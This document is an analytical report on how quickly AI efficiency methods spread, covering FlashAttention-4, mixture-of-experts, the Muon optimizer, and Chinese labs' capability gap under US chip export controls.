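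FlashAttention-4 keeps the blocks and running totals of the 2022 version, and it takes its division of work between threads from FlashAttention-3, as *Sim-FA* (2026) describes. Engineers still have to redo the schedule, the memory layout and the tuning. *FlashAttention-4* has authors from Princeton, Meta, Nvidia and three other organisations, which suggests how much expertise the work requires.

Libraries hide most of this work from users, who call the same PyTorch function whatever the chip. They also adopt new versions much faster than they used to. According to Lambda's *FlashAttention-4 gives the NVIDIA Blackwell platform its most optimized attention kernel yet*, PyTorch announced an experimental FlashAttention-4 option on 5 March 2026, the date on the paper. PyTorch's engineers had worked on the code with its inventors. By then Nvidia had built many of the same techniques into cuDNN,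 its own library. FlashAttention-4 is also easier for engineers to work with, because its main program compiles in 2.5 seconds, compared with 55 seconds for FlashAttention-3.

A developer whose attention code is one version behind loses little time. Suppose attention takes up a fifth of training time and the new version is twice as fast. Training then takes 10% less time. If compute grows fourfold a year, that saving equals just under a month of growth. If attention takes up half of training time, as it might with very long texts, the saving equals two and a half months.

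A change of chip puts new forms of attention at a greater disadvantage. PyTorch's FlexAttention tool lets researchers write their own variants in a few lines of Python. On the H100 generation, these first ran at about 80% of FlashAttention-3's speed, but this later fell to 60% because experts improved the hand-written code faster. On Blackwell, the gap became so large that switching FlexAttention to FlashAttention-4's code made it up to 3.2 times as fast. Without that work, a researcher could have tested a better form of attention on a new chip and rejected it as too slow only because nobody had tuned its code.

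## Mixture-of-experts: from paper to standard practice

Mixture-of-experts changes the model, how its training is split across chips, and the systems that serve it to users, whereas a developer can switch to FlashAttention without changing the model. Mixture-of-experts took about three years to spread, counting from *Switch Transformers* (Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer, 2021), or about eight, counting from *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the modern form of the method.

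### How a router saves arithmetic

Each layer of a Transformer has an attention step followed by a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. In an ordinary, or dense, model, every token goes through the whole block. A mixture-of-experts layer has several of these blocks side by side, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token.

The router is a single matrix. Multiplying a token's numbers by this matrix gives one score per expert. The layer keeps the k highest scores, uses softmax to turn them into weights that add up to one, and combines the experts' outputs:

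y = G₁E₁ + G₂E₂ + … + GₙEₙ

Here E is an expert's output and G is its weight. Experts outside the top k have a weight of zero, so the chips don't have to calculate their outputs. Suppose a layer has eight experts and k is 2. If the two highest scores after exponentiation are 6 and 2, the weights are 0.75 and 0.25, and the layer skips the other six experts.

Mixtral 8x7B, which the French company Mistral released in December 2023, has eight experts and uses two of them for each token. *Mixtral of Experts* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2024) gives its dimensions. Each expert has about 5.64 billion parameters across the model's 32 layers, and the rest of the model has 1.6 billion. The model therefore needs enough memory to store 8 × 5.64 + 1.6 = 46.7 billion parameters, but its arithmetic for each token uses only 2 × 5.64 + 1.6 = 12.9 billion.

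Jiang and colleagues found little sign that the experts specialized by subject, although the name suggests they would. The router distributed biology abstracts, philosophy papers and scientific articles among the experts in almost the same way. Routing depended more on the form of the text. For example, the indentation in computer code always went to the same experts.

DeepSeek-V3 uses a much smaller part of its network for each token. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters are active per token, or 5.5%. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter per token, so training on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 6 × 37 × 10⁹ × 14.8 × 10¹² = 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A dense model with 671 billion parameters would have needed 18 times as much computation for the same text. DeepSeek estimates that this training cost $5.3 million at $2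 per chip-hour. If the chips ran at the same speed, training the dense model would have cost about $97 million. The dense model would presumably also have been better, so the 18-fold difference greatly overstates the efficiency gain.

### Keeping every expert in use

Without some correction, the router tends to send nearly all tokens to the same few experts, which wastes the rest of the model's parameters. Shazeer and colleagues explain that the imbalance reinforces itself, because the favoured experts get more training, improve faster and then receive even more tokens.

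The usual remedy was to add a penalty to the quantity that training minimises. In Fedus and colleagues' version, the penalty for N experts is

α × N × (f₁P₁ + f₂P₂ + … + f_N P_N)

where f is the share of tokens that an expert receives, P is the average probability that the router gives it, and α is a small constant, 0.01 in their experiments. With four experts and a perfectly even split, every f and P is 0.25 and the penalty is α × 1. If one expert gets 70% and the others 10% each, it rises to α × 2.08, and training pushes the router back towards an even split.

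Google's early systems also limited how many tokens an expert could process. With 1,000 tokens, eight experts and 25% spare room, each expert can process 156 tokens. If the router sends 300 tokens to one expert, 144 skip the layer and continue with the output of the earlier layers. More spare room prevents this, but wastes memory and arithmetic on experts that don't fill it.

A strong balancing penalty makes the model worse, since it sometimes steers tokens away from the most suitable expert. DeepSeek mainly uses a gentler method. It adds an adjustable number to each expert's score, and lowers that number slightly when the expert is overloaded or raises it when the expert is underused. Suppose expert A scores 0.60 and expert B scores 0.58, and A is overloaded. Once A's adjustment reaches −0.03, the token goes to B. The adjustment affects only the choice of expert, and the layer still weights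 B's output by its original score. DeepSeek also kept a very small penalty to prevent extreme imbalance within a single text.

### Three years or eight

Shazeer and colleagues placed their experts between the layers of an LSTM, the design that the Transformer was about to replace. *GShard* (Lepikhin, Lee and colleagues, 2020) applied the method to a Transformer with 600 billion parameters that translated 100 languages into English. Fedus and colleagues then simplified the method by sending each token to only one expert, and trained language models with up to 1.6 trillion parameters. Meta used dense models up to the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, then switched to mixture-of-experts with Llama 4, as Lamb recounts.

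| Paper or model | Date | Months since the 2017 paper | Months since *Switch Transformers* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shazeer and colleagues | January 2017 | 0 | |
| *GShard* | June 2020 | 41 | |
| *Switch Transformers* | January 2021 | 48 | 0 |
| Mixtral | December 2023 | 83 | 35 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 95 | 47 |
| Llama 4 | April 2025 | 99 | 51 |

The three-year and eight-year lags have different starting points and different end points. The first runs from *Switch Transformers* to Mixtral, and the second from the 2017 paper to DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4. The lag to Mixtral is three years from *Switch Transformers* and seven from the 2017 paper. The lags to Llama 4 are four and eight years, respectively.

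The longer lag is the better guide to how long a new idea takes to become standard practice, if it succeeds. The shorter lag is better for a method that somebody has already shown to work at large scale on the kind of model developers build.

By the strict definition, the adoption lag is about eight years. Despite later changes to the method, 2017 is a reasonable starting point because Mixtral's formula for choosing experts is almost exactly the one from that year, without the random noise that Shazeer and colleagues added to the scores. Mixtral also dropped the main simplification of *Switch Transformers* and went back to using more than one expert per token.

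It is less certain when mixture-of-experts became standard practice, because Lamb lists successful models but doesn't count what share of new models use the method. By the end of 2025, its users included DeepSeek, Meta, Mistral and the Chinese developer Moonshot, whose Kimi K2 has 384 experts. Most of the leading open-weight models of 2026 probably use it too, since these developers had already built their training and serving systems around it. The method had also become textbook material, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) includes a practice question on Mixtral's total and active parameters.

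### Why it took so long

Experts usually sit on different chips, so each token's numbers have to travel to the chosen experts and back in every mixture-of-experts layer. Shazeer and colleagues point out that a cluster of GPUs can do thousands of operations in the time its network takes to deliver one number. An expert therefore has to do thousands of operations on each number it receives to keep the chips from sitting idle. The researchers made each expert wide enough to do this.

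Splitting tokens among experts also means that each expert processes few tokens at a time. If a machine processes 1,024 tokens and each goes to four of 256 experts, an expert receives 16 on average. Loading its parameters for so few tokens is inefficient. Shazeer and colleagues pooled the tokens from many machines. With 64 machines, each expert would receive an average of 1,024 tokens. Pooling makes the computation more efficient but requires more communication between machines. DeepSeek later wrote its own communication code and scheduled the work so that nearly all transfers happen while the chips are calculating.

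Most developers had no software for this. Lepikhin and colleagues complained in 2020 that TensorFlow and PyTorch, the common libraries, lacked efficient support for splitting one model across many chips. Their software let developers mark how to divide the main parts of a model, and a compiler handled the rest. But it ran on Google's TPU chips, and *Switch Transformers* was also designed around them, while most other researchers used PyTorch. Mistral had to contribute code to vLLM, a popular open-source program for serving models, so that others could run Mixtral efficiently. According to Lamb, mixture-of-experts models can be 3 to 15 times slower than dense ones without suitable software, even though they do less arithmetic.

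Training was also unstable. When Fedus and colleagues stored all numbers in a 16-bit format, a model with 32 experts diverged, meaning it failed to learn. With 32-bit numbers it trained normally but processed 1,160 examples a second instead of 1,390. They recovered the full speed by using 32-bit numbers only inside the router. Even with this change, their 395-billion-parameter model, Switch-XXL, was sometimes unstable, and they ended its training early. DeepSeek reports that it never had to go back to an earlier version of DeepSeek-V3 during training, although it did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers.

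Better text prediction did not always lead to better results on other tasks. Switch-XXL predicted text better than Google's dense T5-XXL after the same number of training steps. But an early version of Switch-XXL, trained on about half as much text as T5-XXL, scored 87.5 on a set of language-understanding tests, compared with 89.3 for the dense model.

Meanwhile, dense models kept improving, which Fedus and colleagues give as one reason few developers had tried mixture-of-experts. They add that chips and dense models had evolved to suit each other. A developer whose compute grows fourfold a year has twice as much after six months, which is equivalent to a twofold efficiency gain. Rebuilding the training and serving systems for the same gain could easily take as long and might fail.

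Google had published solutions to many of the training problems by early 2021, so the remaining three years of delay seem to be due more to a shortage of software outside Google and a lack of urgency. Mistral's release also suggests that the delay wasn't a fixed engineering period, since one company supplied both a good model and the code to serve it. This weakens the case for Lamb's rule that changes to serving systems take at least 36 months.

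### What closed laboratories may have done earlier

Closed laboratories may have used mixture-of-experts earlier than these dates suggest. Users can't see whether a model has experts, and they can't reliably infer it from speed or price, which also depend on the chips, the software and the profit margin.

Google is the most obvious candidate for early use, because its researchers wrote the papers of 2017, 2020 and 2021. It had working software by mid-2020 and could have used the method in its own products without announcing it. OpenAI may also have been an early user. Unconfirmed rumours describe GPT-4, which it released in March 2023, as a mixture-of-experts model, but OpenAI has not published the design. If the rumours are right, the method reached a frontier model 26 months after *Switch Transformers* and nine months before Mixtral. Mixtral was not a frontier model. It performed about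 as well as GPT-3.5, and GPT-4 was clearly ahead of it in human ratings.

Secret use shortens the lag between the paper and first frontier use, but it has less effect on the lag for the rest of the industry, because other developers could not copy code they had not seen.

### How large are the gains?

The early papers reported very large savings:

| Comparison | Saving |
|---|---|
| 2017 model against the best earlier LSTM, at slightly better quality | 17-fold in arithmetic, 7.9-fold in GPU time |
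| *GShard* translation model against Google's best dense one | 10.7-fold in chip time |
| Switch-Base against T5-Base, with equal arithmetic per token | 7-fold in training time |
| Switch-Base against T5-Large, which does 3.5 times as much arithmetic per token | 2.5-fold in training time |

The first row shows how much of the benefit can disappear in practice. The 2017 model did a seventeenth of the arithmetic, but each GPU achieved 0.74 trillion operations a second instead of 1.09 trillion. The arithmetic count also excludes the model's output layer, which still takes time to run.

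The choice of baseline matters just as much. T5-Base is small, and anyone with enough compute to train it for seven times as long would do better to train a larger dense model. Against T5-Large, the speedup falls from 7-fold to 2.5-fold.

Gundlach and colleagues estimate an even smaller training gain, of 2-fold or less. They based this on other people's studies, because routing and balancing are hard to get right in models as small as theirs. One of the studies found slightly less than 2-fold and another considerably less. A third reported more, but did not compare models at equal compute. Their estimate stops at 2023. Researchers have since found better ways to choose the number of experts, which may be why the later studies that Forethought cites found much larger gains.

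For serving, Lamb estimates that mixture-of-experts models produce 2 to 3 times as many tokens from the same hardware as dense models of similar quality, rather than the 5 to 7 times that vendors advertise. The advantage shrinks to between 1.3 and 1.5 times for very long texts, because experts replace only the feed-forward blocks and the model still has to store and read the keys and values of every earlier token. These figures are rough and come from Lamb's own collection of published results.

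The 2-fold and 2- to 3-fold estimates are compatible. One measures the compute needed to train a model to a given quality and the other measures how fast the finished model runs, so a developer can gain from both.

Comparisons between finished models are less reliable. Mixtral matched or beat Meta's dense Llama 2 70B on most tests with a fifth of the active parameters. But Mistral's dense 7B model had beaten Llama 2 13B on most of the same tests, so some of Mixtral's lead probably came from better data or training.

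### When memory is expensive

Mixture-of-experts saves arithmetic but needs memory for every expert, including those a given token doesn't use. Its advantage depends on the relative price of memory and arithmetic. Suppose a dense model with 100 billion parameters is as good as a mixture-of-experts model with 200 billion, of which 25 billion are active. For each million tokens, the dense model costs 20 cents in memory and 80 cents in arithmetic, or $1 in total. The mixture-of-experts model needs twice the memory and a quarter of the arithmetic, so it costs 40 cents in memory and 20 cents in arithmetic, or 60 cents in total.

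| Prices | Dense | Mixture-of-experts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting prices | $1.00 | $0.60 | 40% cheaper |
| Memory costs twice as much | $1.20 | $1.00 | 17% cheaper |
| Memory costs three times as much | $1.40 | $1.40 | none |
| Memory costs four times as much | $1.60 | $1.80 | 13% dearer |
| Arithmetic costs twice as much | $1.80 | $0.80 | 56% cheaper |

The memory shortage of 2025 and 2026 pushed prices toward the middle rows. A shortage of processing power has the opposite effect, which is one reason mixture-of-experts suited DeepSeek under export controls.

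Expensive memory is a bigger problem for services with few users. At one byte per parameter, DeepSeek-V3 takes up 671 gigabytes, so it needs at least nine chips with 80 gigabytes each, while a dense model with 37 billion parameters fits on one. A company with few customers would have to pay for nine chips that sit mostly idle. A service with millions of users needs hundreds of chips for the arithmetic anyway, and can spread the experts among them. Jiang and colleagues recommend mixture-of-experts for systems that process many requests together. A rise in memory prices could therefore push small operators back to dense models while the largest laboratories continue to use mixture-of-experts.

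Developers can save memory by training a small dense model to imitate a large mixture-of-experts model. Fedus and colleagues did this to shrink a model from 3.8 billion parameters to 223 million, but the smaller model kept only about 30% of the larger one's advantage over an ordinary dense model with 223 million parameters. Developers can also use fewer experts from the start. Llama 4 Scout has 16 experts and 109 billion parameters, while Llama 4 Maverick has 128 experts and 400 billion. Both use 17 billion parameters per token, so they need about the same amount of computation for each token, but Scout's parameters take up little more than a quarter of the memory that Maverick's do.

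## Muon: an optimizer still spreading

An optimizer is the rule that turns a model's errors into changes to its parameters during training. Developers can replace it without changing the systems that serve the finished model, so a better optimizer should spread more easily than mixture-of-experts did. The researcher Keller Jordan released the Muon optimizer in October 2024, and by July 2025 the Chinese developer Moonshot AI had used it to train a trillion-parameter model. Studies' estimates of how much training compute Muon saves still range from a tenth to half.

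### What an optimizer does

At each training step, the model predicts a batch of text, and the computer calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss. This list of effects is the gradient. The simplest optimizer moves every parameter slightly against its gradient. But gradients are noisy and vary greatly in size, so some parameters overshoot while others hardly move.

AdamW, the usual choice, deals with this by keeping two running averages for each parameter w, one of its gradient (m) and one of its squared gradient (v):

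w ← w − η × (m/√v + λw)

The learning rate η sets the step size, and λ sets the weight decay, a slight pull towards zero. m/√v is 1 whether a parameter's gradient is always 0.001 or always 10. If the gradient keeps changing sign, m stays near zero and the parameter barely moves.

AdamW updates each parameter using only that parameter's own history, so developers can split the work among thousands of chips however they like. Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026), in *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, call it the easiest optimizer to scale for this reason. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, list ten alternatives with claimed speedups of 1.4 to 3 times, but the only notable exception they found to AdamW's dominance in real large-scale training was Moonshot's Kimi K2, which used a version of Muon.

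### Muon's update

Most of a Transformer's parameters belong to matrices, which turn one list of numbers into another. AdamW treats each entry separately, while Muon updates the matrix as a whole:

1. Add the new gradient G to a fading sum of earlier ones, M ← 0.95M + G.
2. Replace M with a nearby matrix O that is approximately orthogonal, meaning that it stretches every direction by about the same amount.
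3. Subtract a small multiple of O from the weights.

Suppose M has the rows (5, 4) and (4, 5). It multiplies the input (1, 1) by 9 but leaves (1, −1) unchanged. An update with M itself would therefore mostly change how the layer responds to the first input. If the gradients had been steady, AdamW would turn all four entries into 1. That matrix doubles (1, 1) but turns (1, −1), the weaker direction, into zero. The orthogonal matrix nearest to M has the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), and scales both inputs equally.

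Computing that matrix exactly is slow, so Muon approximates it. It divides M by the square root of the sum of its squared entries, here 9.06, and then repeats this formula five times:

X ← 3.4445X − 4.7750(XXᵀ)X + 2.0315(XXᵀ)²X

| Repetitions | Stretch of (1, 1) | Stretch of (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 1.11 | 1.05 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 0.75 |

The values never settle at exactly 1, but Jordan found that anything between about 0.7 and 1.3 works. The formula needs only matrix multiplications, which GPUs do quickly.

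Liu, Su and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* that stretching all directions equally helps because it stops the weights from learning along only a few dominant ones. They found that Muon spread learning more evenly in over 90% of a model's weight matrices, but this doesn't prove that the evenness causes the gain.

Muon also stores one running total per parameter instead of two. For a trillion parameters, at four bytes per total, this saves four terabytes of memory, as much as fifty 80-gigabyte chips hold.

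### From a speed contest to trillion-parameter models

Muon first succeeded in October 2024, when it raised the record speed by 35% in a contest to train a small GPT-2-style model as fast as possible. Jordan's team also tried it on models of up to 1.5 billion parameters but left open whether it would work on much larger ones.

The original version of Muon had problems at larger scale. Liu and colleagues, most of them at Moonshot, trained an 800-million-parameter model on 100 billion tokens and found that Muon learned faster than AdamW at first, but some weights kept growing and the advantage faded. Adding AdamW's weight decay fixed this. They also found that the typical size of an entry in Muon's update depends on the shape of the matrix. It is 1/32 for a 1,024 by 1,024 matrix and 1/64 for a 1,024 by 4,096 matrix. They rescaled the updates to a typical size of 0.2, close to AdamW's, so that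 developers could reuse their AdamW learning rates. With both changes, they trained Moonlight, a 16-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, on 5.7 trillion tokens.

Kimi K2 needed another correction because attention scores can grow out of control in large models trained with Muon. Moonshot's stabilised version, MuonClip, shrinks the weights that produce queries and keys when the scores get too high. DeepSeek skipped this step in its V4 models because their architecture already normalises queries and keys, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). DeepSeek used Muon for most of the network and kept AdamW for a few parts, such as the layers that read in and predict tokens.

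| Use of Muon | Date | Months since release |
|---|---|---|
| Moonlight, 16 billion parameters | February 2025 | 4 |
| Kimi K2, 1 trillion | July 2025 | 9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 1.6 trillion | April 2026 | 18 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | September 2026 | 23 |

Nvidia's *DeepSeek V4 Pro* gives the April date. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a newer variant of Muon that updates each attention head separately, and reports that the variant's advantage was confirmed in Z.ai's GLM-5 and Moonshot's Kimi K3. At least three developers of leading open-weight models have therefore used Muon.

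OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not disclose which optimizer they use for their leading models. Some open-weight developers don't either. For example, Liu and colleagues listed the optimizer of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B as "Unknown". Nobody outside these companies can tell whether most new leading models use Muon, so the length of its adoption lag is unknown.

Software was an obstacle, but developers overcame it fairly quickly. Muon needs whole matrices, while standard training software splits them across chips. Jordan had estimated that Muon would add only 0.5% to the arithmetic of training Llama 3.1 405B. *Dion* (2025) objected that existing software would make many chips repeat the same work. If all 1,024 chips that share a set of layers in that training run repeated the work, Muon would add about 500% instead.

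Nvidia's solution, now in Megatron-LM, gives each chip whole matrices to update. On a Kimi K2 configuration, Nvidia measured 1,051 trillion operations per second per chip with AdamW and 1,080 trillion with Muon. But 51 trillion of the Muon total were the optimizer's own calculations, so training took about 2% longer per token. PyTorch now includes Muon too, and lets users choose between Jordan's scaling and Moonshot's.

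### A tenth or a half?

Liu and colleagues trained models of five sizes, from 0.4 to 1.5 billion parameters, and estimated that Muon needs about 52% of AdamW's compute to reach the same loss. By the delay formula, that saving equals 5.7 months of compute growth at fourfold a year.

The paper's fitted loss curves suggest that Muon's compute saving shrinks with scale. The curves are 2.506 × C^(−0.052) for Muon and 2.608 × C^(−0.054) for AdamW, so AdamW improves slightly faster as compute C grows. If C is in petaFLOP/s-days, the unit that gives plausible losses, the saving falls from about half in the tested range to about 30% at the scale of DeepSeek-V3. The exponents are so close that rounding alone could make this estimate of the decline much too fast or too slow.

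Wen and colleagues found a much smaller gain. They compared AdamW with ten other optimizers on models of 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters, tuning each optimizer separately. Changing only the learning rate in a popular AdamW recipe made training up to twice as fast, so many claimed twofold speedups came from badly tuned baselines. Muon's speedup fell from as much as 1.4-fold on the smallest models to 1.1-fold at 1.2 billion parameters, where the two optimizers scored about the same on other tests (an average of 66.98 for Muon and 67.15 for AdamW). A 1.1-fold speedup equals less than a month of compute growth.

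Wen and colleagues extrapolate that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters, but they tested nothing that large. A follow-up, *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026), again found a gain of about 10% for ordinary Muon at 1.2 billion parameters. A variant that holds the size of the weight matrices fixed was 20–30% faster, and reached a lower loss than AdamW at 8 billion. So the decline may be limited to ordinary Muon, although the researchers chose the settings for the 8-billion-parameter runs by hand.

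Moonshot's largest direct comparison has a different weakness, which is that it tested models partway through training. Liu and colleagues trained a second version of Moonlight with AdamW instead of Muon and compared the two after 1.2 trillion tokens. The Muon model was well ahead on one programming test (37.2 against 29.3) and behind on one reasoning test (43.2 against 45.3). But the learning rate had not yet fallen to its final level, and Wen and colleagues show that rankings can reverse as it falls.

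Khona and colleagues at Nvidia ran the largest published comparisons among these studies, on mixture-of-experts models with 30 and 72 billion parameters. Muon reached a lower loss than AdamW. At equal batch size, the smaller model averaged 82.5 in mathematics with Muon and 79.7 with AdamW, and the two optimizers tied in programming. The larger model did better in programming with Muon but worse in mathematics, averaging 80.8 against 84.0 with AdamW, though its Muon run used batches twice as large.

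Muon's most useful advantage for a company with many chips may be that it works well with very large batches. Larger batches let more chips work at the same time, but with AdamW, a model learns less from each token when batches get very large. With Muon, Khona and colleagues tripled the batch from 25 million to 75 million tokens, which cuts a run of 3 trillion tokens from about 120,000 updates to 40,000. This makes training finish sooner but doesn't reduce the total arithmetic.

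These runs used about 5 × 10²² FLOP each, a ten-thousandth of the estimated training compute for Grok 4. DeepSeek and Moonshot have trained models with Muon using far more compute, but without matching AdamW runs for comparison, the larger runs show only that Muon works, not how much compute it saves.

### The cost of finding out

A developer that switches optimizers for its biggest run could lose more than it saves. Suppose Muon either works or fails after using up half the run's budget. If success saves 9% of the compute, as a 1.1-fold speedup does, the developer should switch only if it is at least 85% sure Muon will work. If success saves half the compute, it needs to be only 50% sure.

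Problems that appear late are a realistic worry. Muon's growing weights appeared only in longer runs, and a possible further problem emerged two years after its release. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (Li, Gai and colleagues, 2026) found that, with enough pre-training data, models trained with AdamW do better than those trained with Muon after fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to particular tasks. AdamW overtook Muon with less data per parameter in larger models. A developer who looked only at the pre-training loss would miss this.

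Testing reduces the risk but needs chips. At the earlier figure of 4.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, one of Nvidia's runs costs about $110,000 and a run like Grok 4's costs about $1.1 billion. Testing both optimizers at a tenth of that scale would cost $220 million, while a 1.1-fold speedup would save only $100 million on the final run. Testing at a hundredth of the scale would cost $22 million, which is easier to justify but leaves more doubt about the result.

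Tuning requires additional compute. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) favours Muon after tests on models of up to 4 billion parameters, and proposes a search that tries fewer settings as the model grows. With this method, the final run gets more than 20% of the total compute, so the search can still use up to four times as much as the run.

Small tests can also make Muon look worse than it is. *When Does Muon Actually Win* (2026) found that Muon beat AdamW on test loss in all 20 equal-data comparisons, but AdamW won on language models when the benchmark counted training time. Muon's own calculations took more than half of that time on the study's single accelerator. These calculations take about as long for a small batch as for a large one, so they can slow training noticeably at a laboratory with few chips but hardly at all at a large laboratory. Muon was also more sensitive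 to poor settings. With one setting picked at random, it fell 13.7% short of the best result on average, compared with 7.5% for AdamW.

Moonshot kept its testing costs down by increasing the scale in steps and releasing the intermediate model. The largest run it reported purely as a test was a version of Moonlight trained with AdamW on 1.2 trillion tokens, which would cost about $36,000 at the same rate. DeepSeek could then draw on Moonshot's results, so it took less risk.

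### Scarce chips and the decision to switch

Higher chip prices alone shouldn't change the decision much, because they raise the value of the saving and the cost of the test by the same proportion. They might speed up adoption slightly, because engineers' time becomes cheaper relative to the chips it saves.

A shortage that forces developers to shrink their final runs has the opposite effect. Suppose a run takes 100 units of compute, a test takes 4, and Muon has a 60% chance of saving 10% of the run. The expected saving is 6 units, so the test is worthwhile. If the developer has only enough chips for a 50-unit run, the expected saving falls to 3 units and the test is no longer worthwhile. Once others have published convincing results, however, the developer can do a smaller test or none, so even a modest saving is worth having.

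Muon has a clearer advantage when memory is scarce. DeepSeek replaced Adam, AdamW's predecessor, for some very large tables in V4.1-Flash because Adam's second running average took up too much memory. The replacement, like Muon, stores only one running average.

Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai have had fewer chips than the leading American laboratories, which fits the idea that scarcity speeds up adoption. But three cases are weak evidence, especially since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google may have switched to Muon too.

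## Chinese laboratories under chip export controls

Chinese AI developers have faced a chip shortage since October 2022, when the US government first restricted exports of the most powerful AI chips to China. American developers could keep buying these chips, so the controls show what happens when only one group of developers is short of them. Most estimates put the best Chinese models about half a year behind the best American ones, although China has perhaps a tenth of the compute or less.

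### The rules up to November 2026

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the export rules. The 2022 version limited the speed of both the chips and the links between them, so Nvidia sold China the H800, an H100 with slower links. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s. BIS banned the H800 too in October 2023. Policy on weaker chips has changed repeatedly. The government stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 in April 2025, allowed them again that summer, and in December 2025 announced that it would permit sales of the faster H200.

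Chinese companies could still rent computing time abroad. The 2023 rule barred exports to other countries if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China, but it did not say whether that covered rented computing time. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the largest importers of AI chips, as data centres there rented capacity to Chinese companies. BIS now says these rentals have been illegal since 2023.

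In November 2026, BIS closed much of this gap with a rule meant to stop companies from getting around the controls through "data centers in third countries" (BIS, 2026). The rule took effect on 19 November (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that gives a Chinese company access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). They also need one for most shipments to Brazil and the four Southeast Asian countries.

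Total processing performance is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. An H100 does 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its total processing performance is about 15,800. The limit is therefore close to the 750 H100s given in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At a quarter of their peak speed, 750 H100s do about 5.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP a year. They could train DeepSeek-V3 in under seven months, but would need 85 years to train Grok 4.

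Data centres that already serve Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence, so the rule will mainly affect training in 2027. Some developers may have run short of chips sooner. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, delayed a release because it had lost access to chips.

### How large the shortage is

In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI, and OpenAI spent even more. But MiniMax and Z.ai are small, and the gap between the largest American and Chinese technology companies is a little narrower. Heffernan (2026), in *United States vs China*, cites a projection that Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Oracle would invest $764 billion in 2026, about 7.5 times the $102 billion for Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance.

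A gap in spending can differ a lot from the gap in compute. A Chinese company that pays the reported $2.8 million for a rack of B300 chips gets less than a quarter as much compute per dollar as a buyer abroad. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* puts the gap in total AI computing power between the United States and China at roughly 16-fold.

Chinese laboratories are short of chips because of low revenue as well as export controls. According to 80,000 Hours, China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. Even if the US lifted every restriction, they could not afford as many chips as the two American companies.

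### How many months behind

Epoch AI uses its Capabilities Index to measure how far Chinese models lag behind American ones. For each day, it takes the best Chinese model's score and counts the time since the last day on which no American model had beaten that score by more than one point. Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when Moonshot released it on 20 April 2026. The first American model to beat that by more than a point was Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released on 18 November 2025, so the gap was five months on the day Kimi K2.6 came out. The gap then grew by a day every day until a better Chinese model came out.

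Chinese models trailed the leading US models by an average of seven months from 2023 to 2025. The gap peaked at 14 months in May 2024, just before a Chinese model first beat GPT-4, and was never less than four months.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* concludes that the gap has "effectively closed". It uses Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which. In March 2026 the best American model, Claude Opus 4.6, led ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview by 39 points, or 2.7%. The percentage means little because the zero point of Arena's scale is arbitrary. Arena's scores work like chess ratings, so a 39-point lead means that people prefer the American model's answer about 56% of the time. The top American score had risen 98 points in the previous 13 months, so 39 points corresponds to about five months of progress. Stanford's result is therefore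 much closer to Epoch AI's than its wording suggests.

CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI models, found a larger gap. It estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro, the best Chinese model it had tested by April 2026, was about eight months behind. CAISI estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty from which tasks each model solves. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 on the resulting scale and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, which means that GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time on a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro has an even chance of solving.

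Moonshot's Kimi K3 narrowed the gap with American models in July 2026. Interconnects, a newsletter by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, put the gap at perhaps three to five months, down from six to nine. Axios went further with the headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Kimi K3 ranked first in Arena's test of front-end web programming, but it solved only about 39% of FrontierMath's hardest problems, while some American models solved close to 90%, as The Decoder reports. The lag also looked large in hacking. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the model completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

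| Estimate of the Chinese lag | Period | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, average | 2023–2025 | 7 |
| Stanford HAI, converted from Arena points | March 2026 | about 5 |
| CAISI, for DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | about 8 |
| Interconnects, after Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 3–5 |
| Epoch AI, for Z.ai's GLM-5.3, as Ahmed reports | November 2026 | 6–7 |
| 80,000 Hours | December 2026 | 6.5 |

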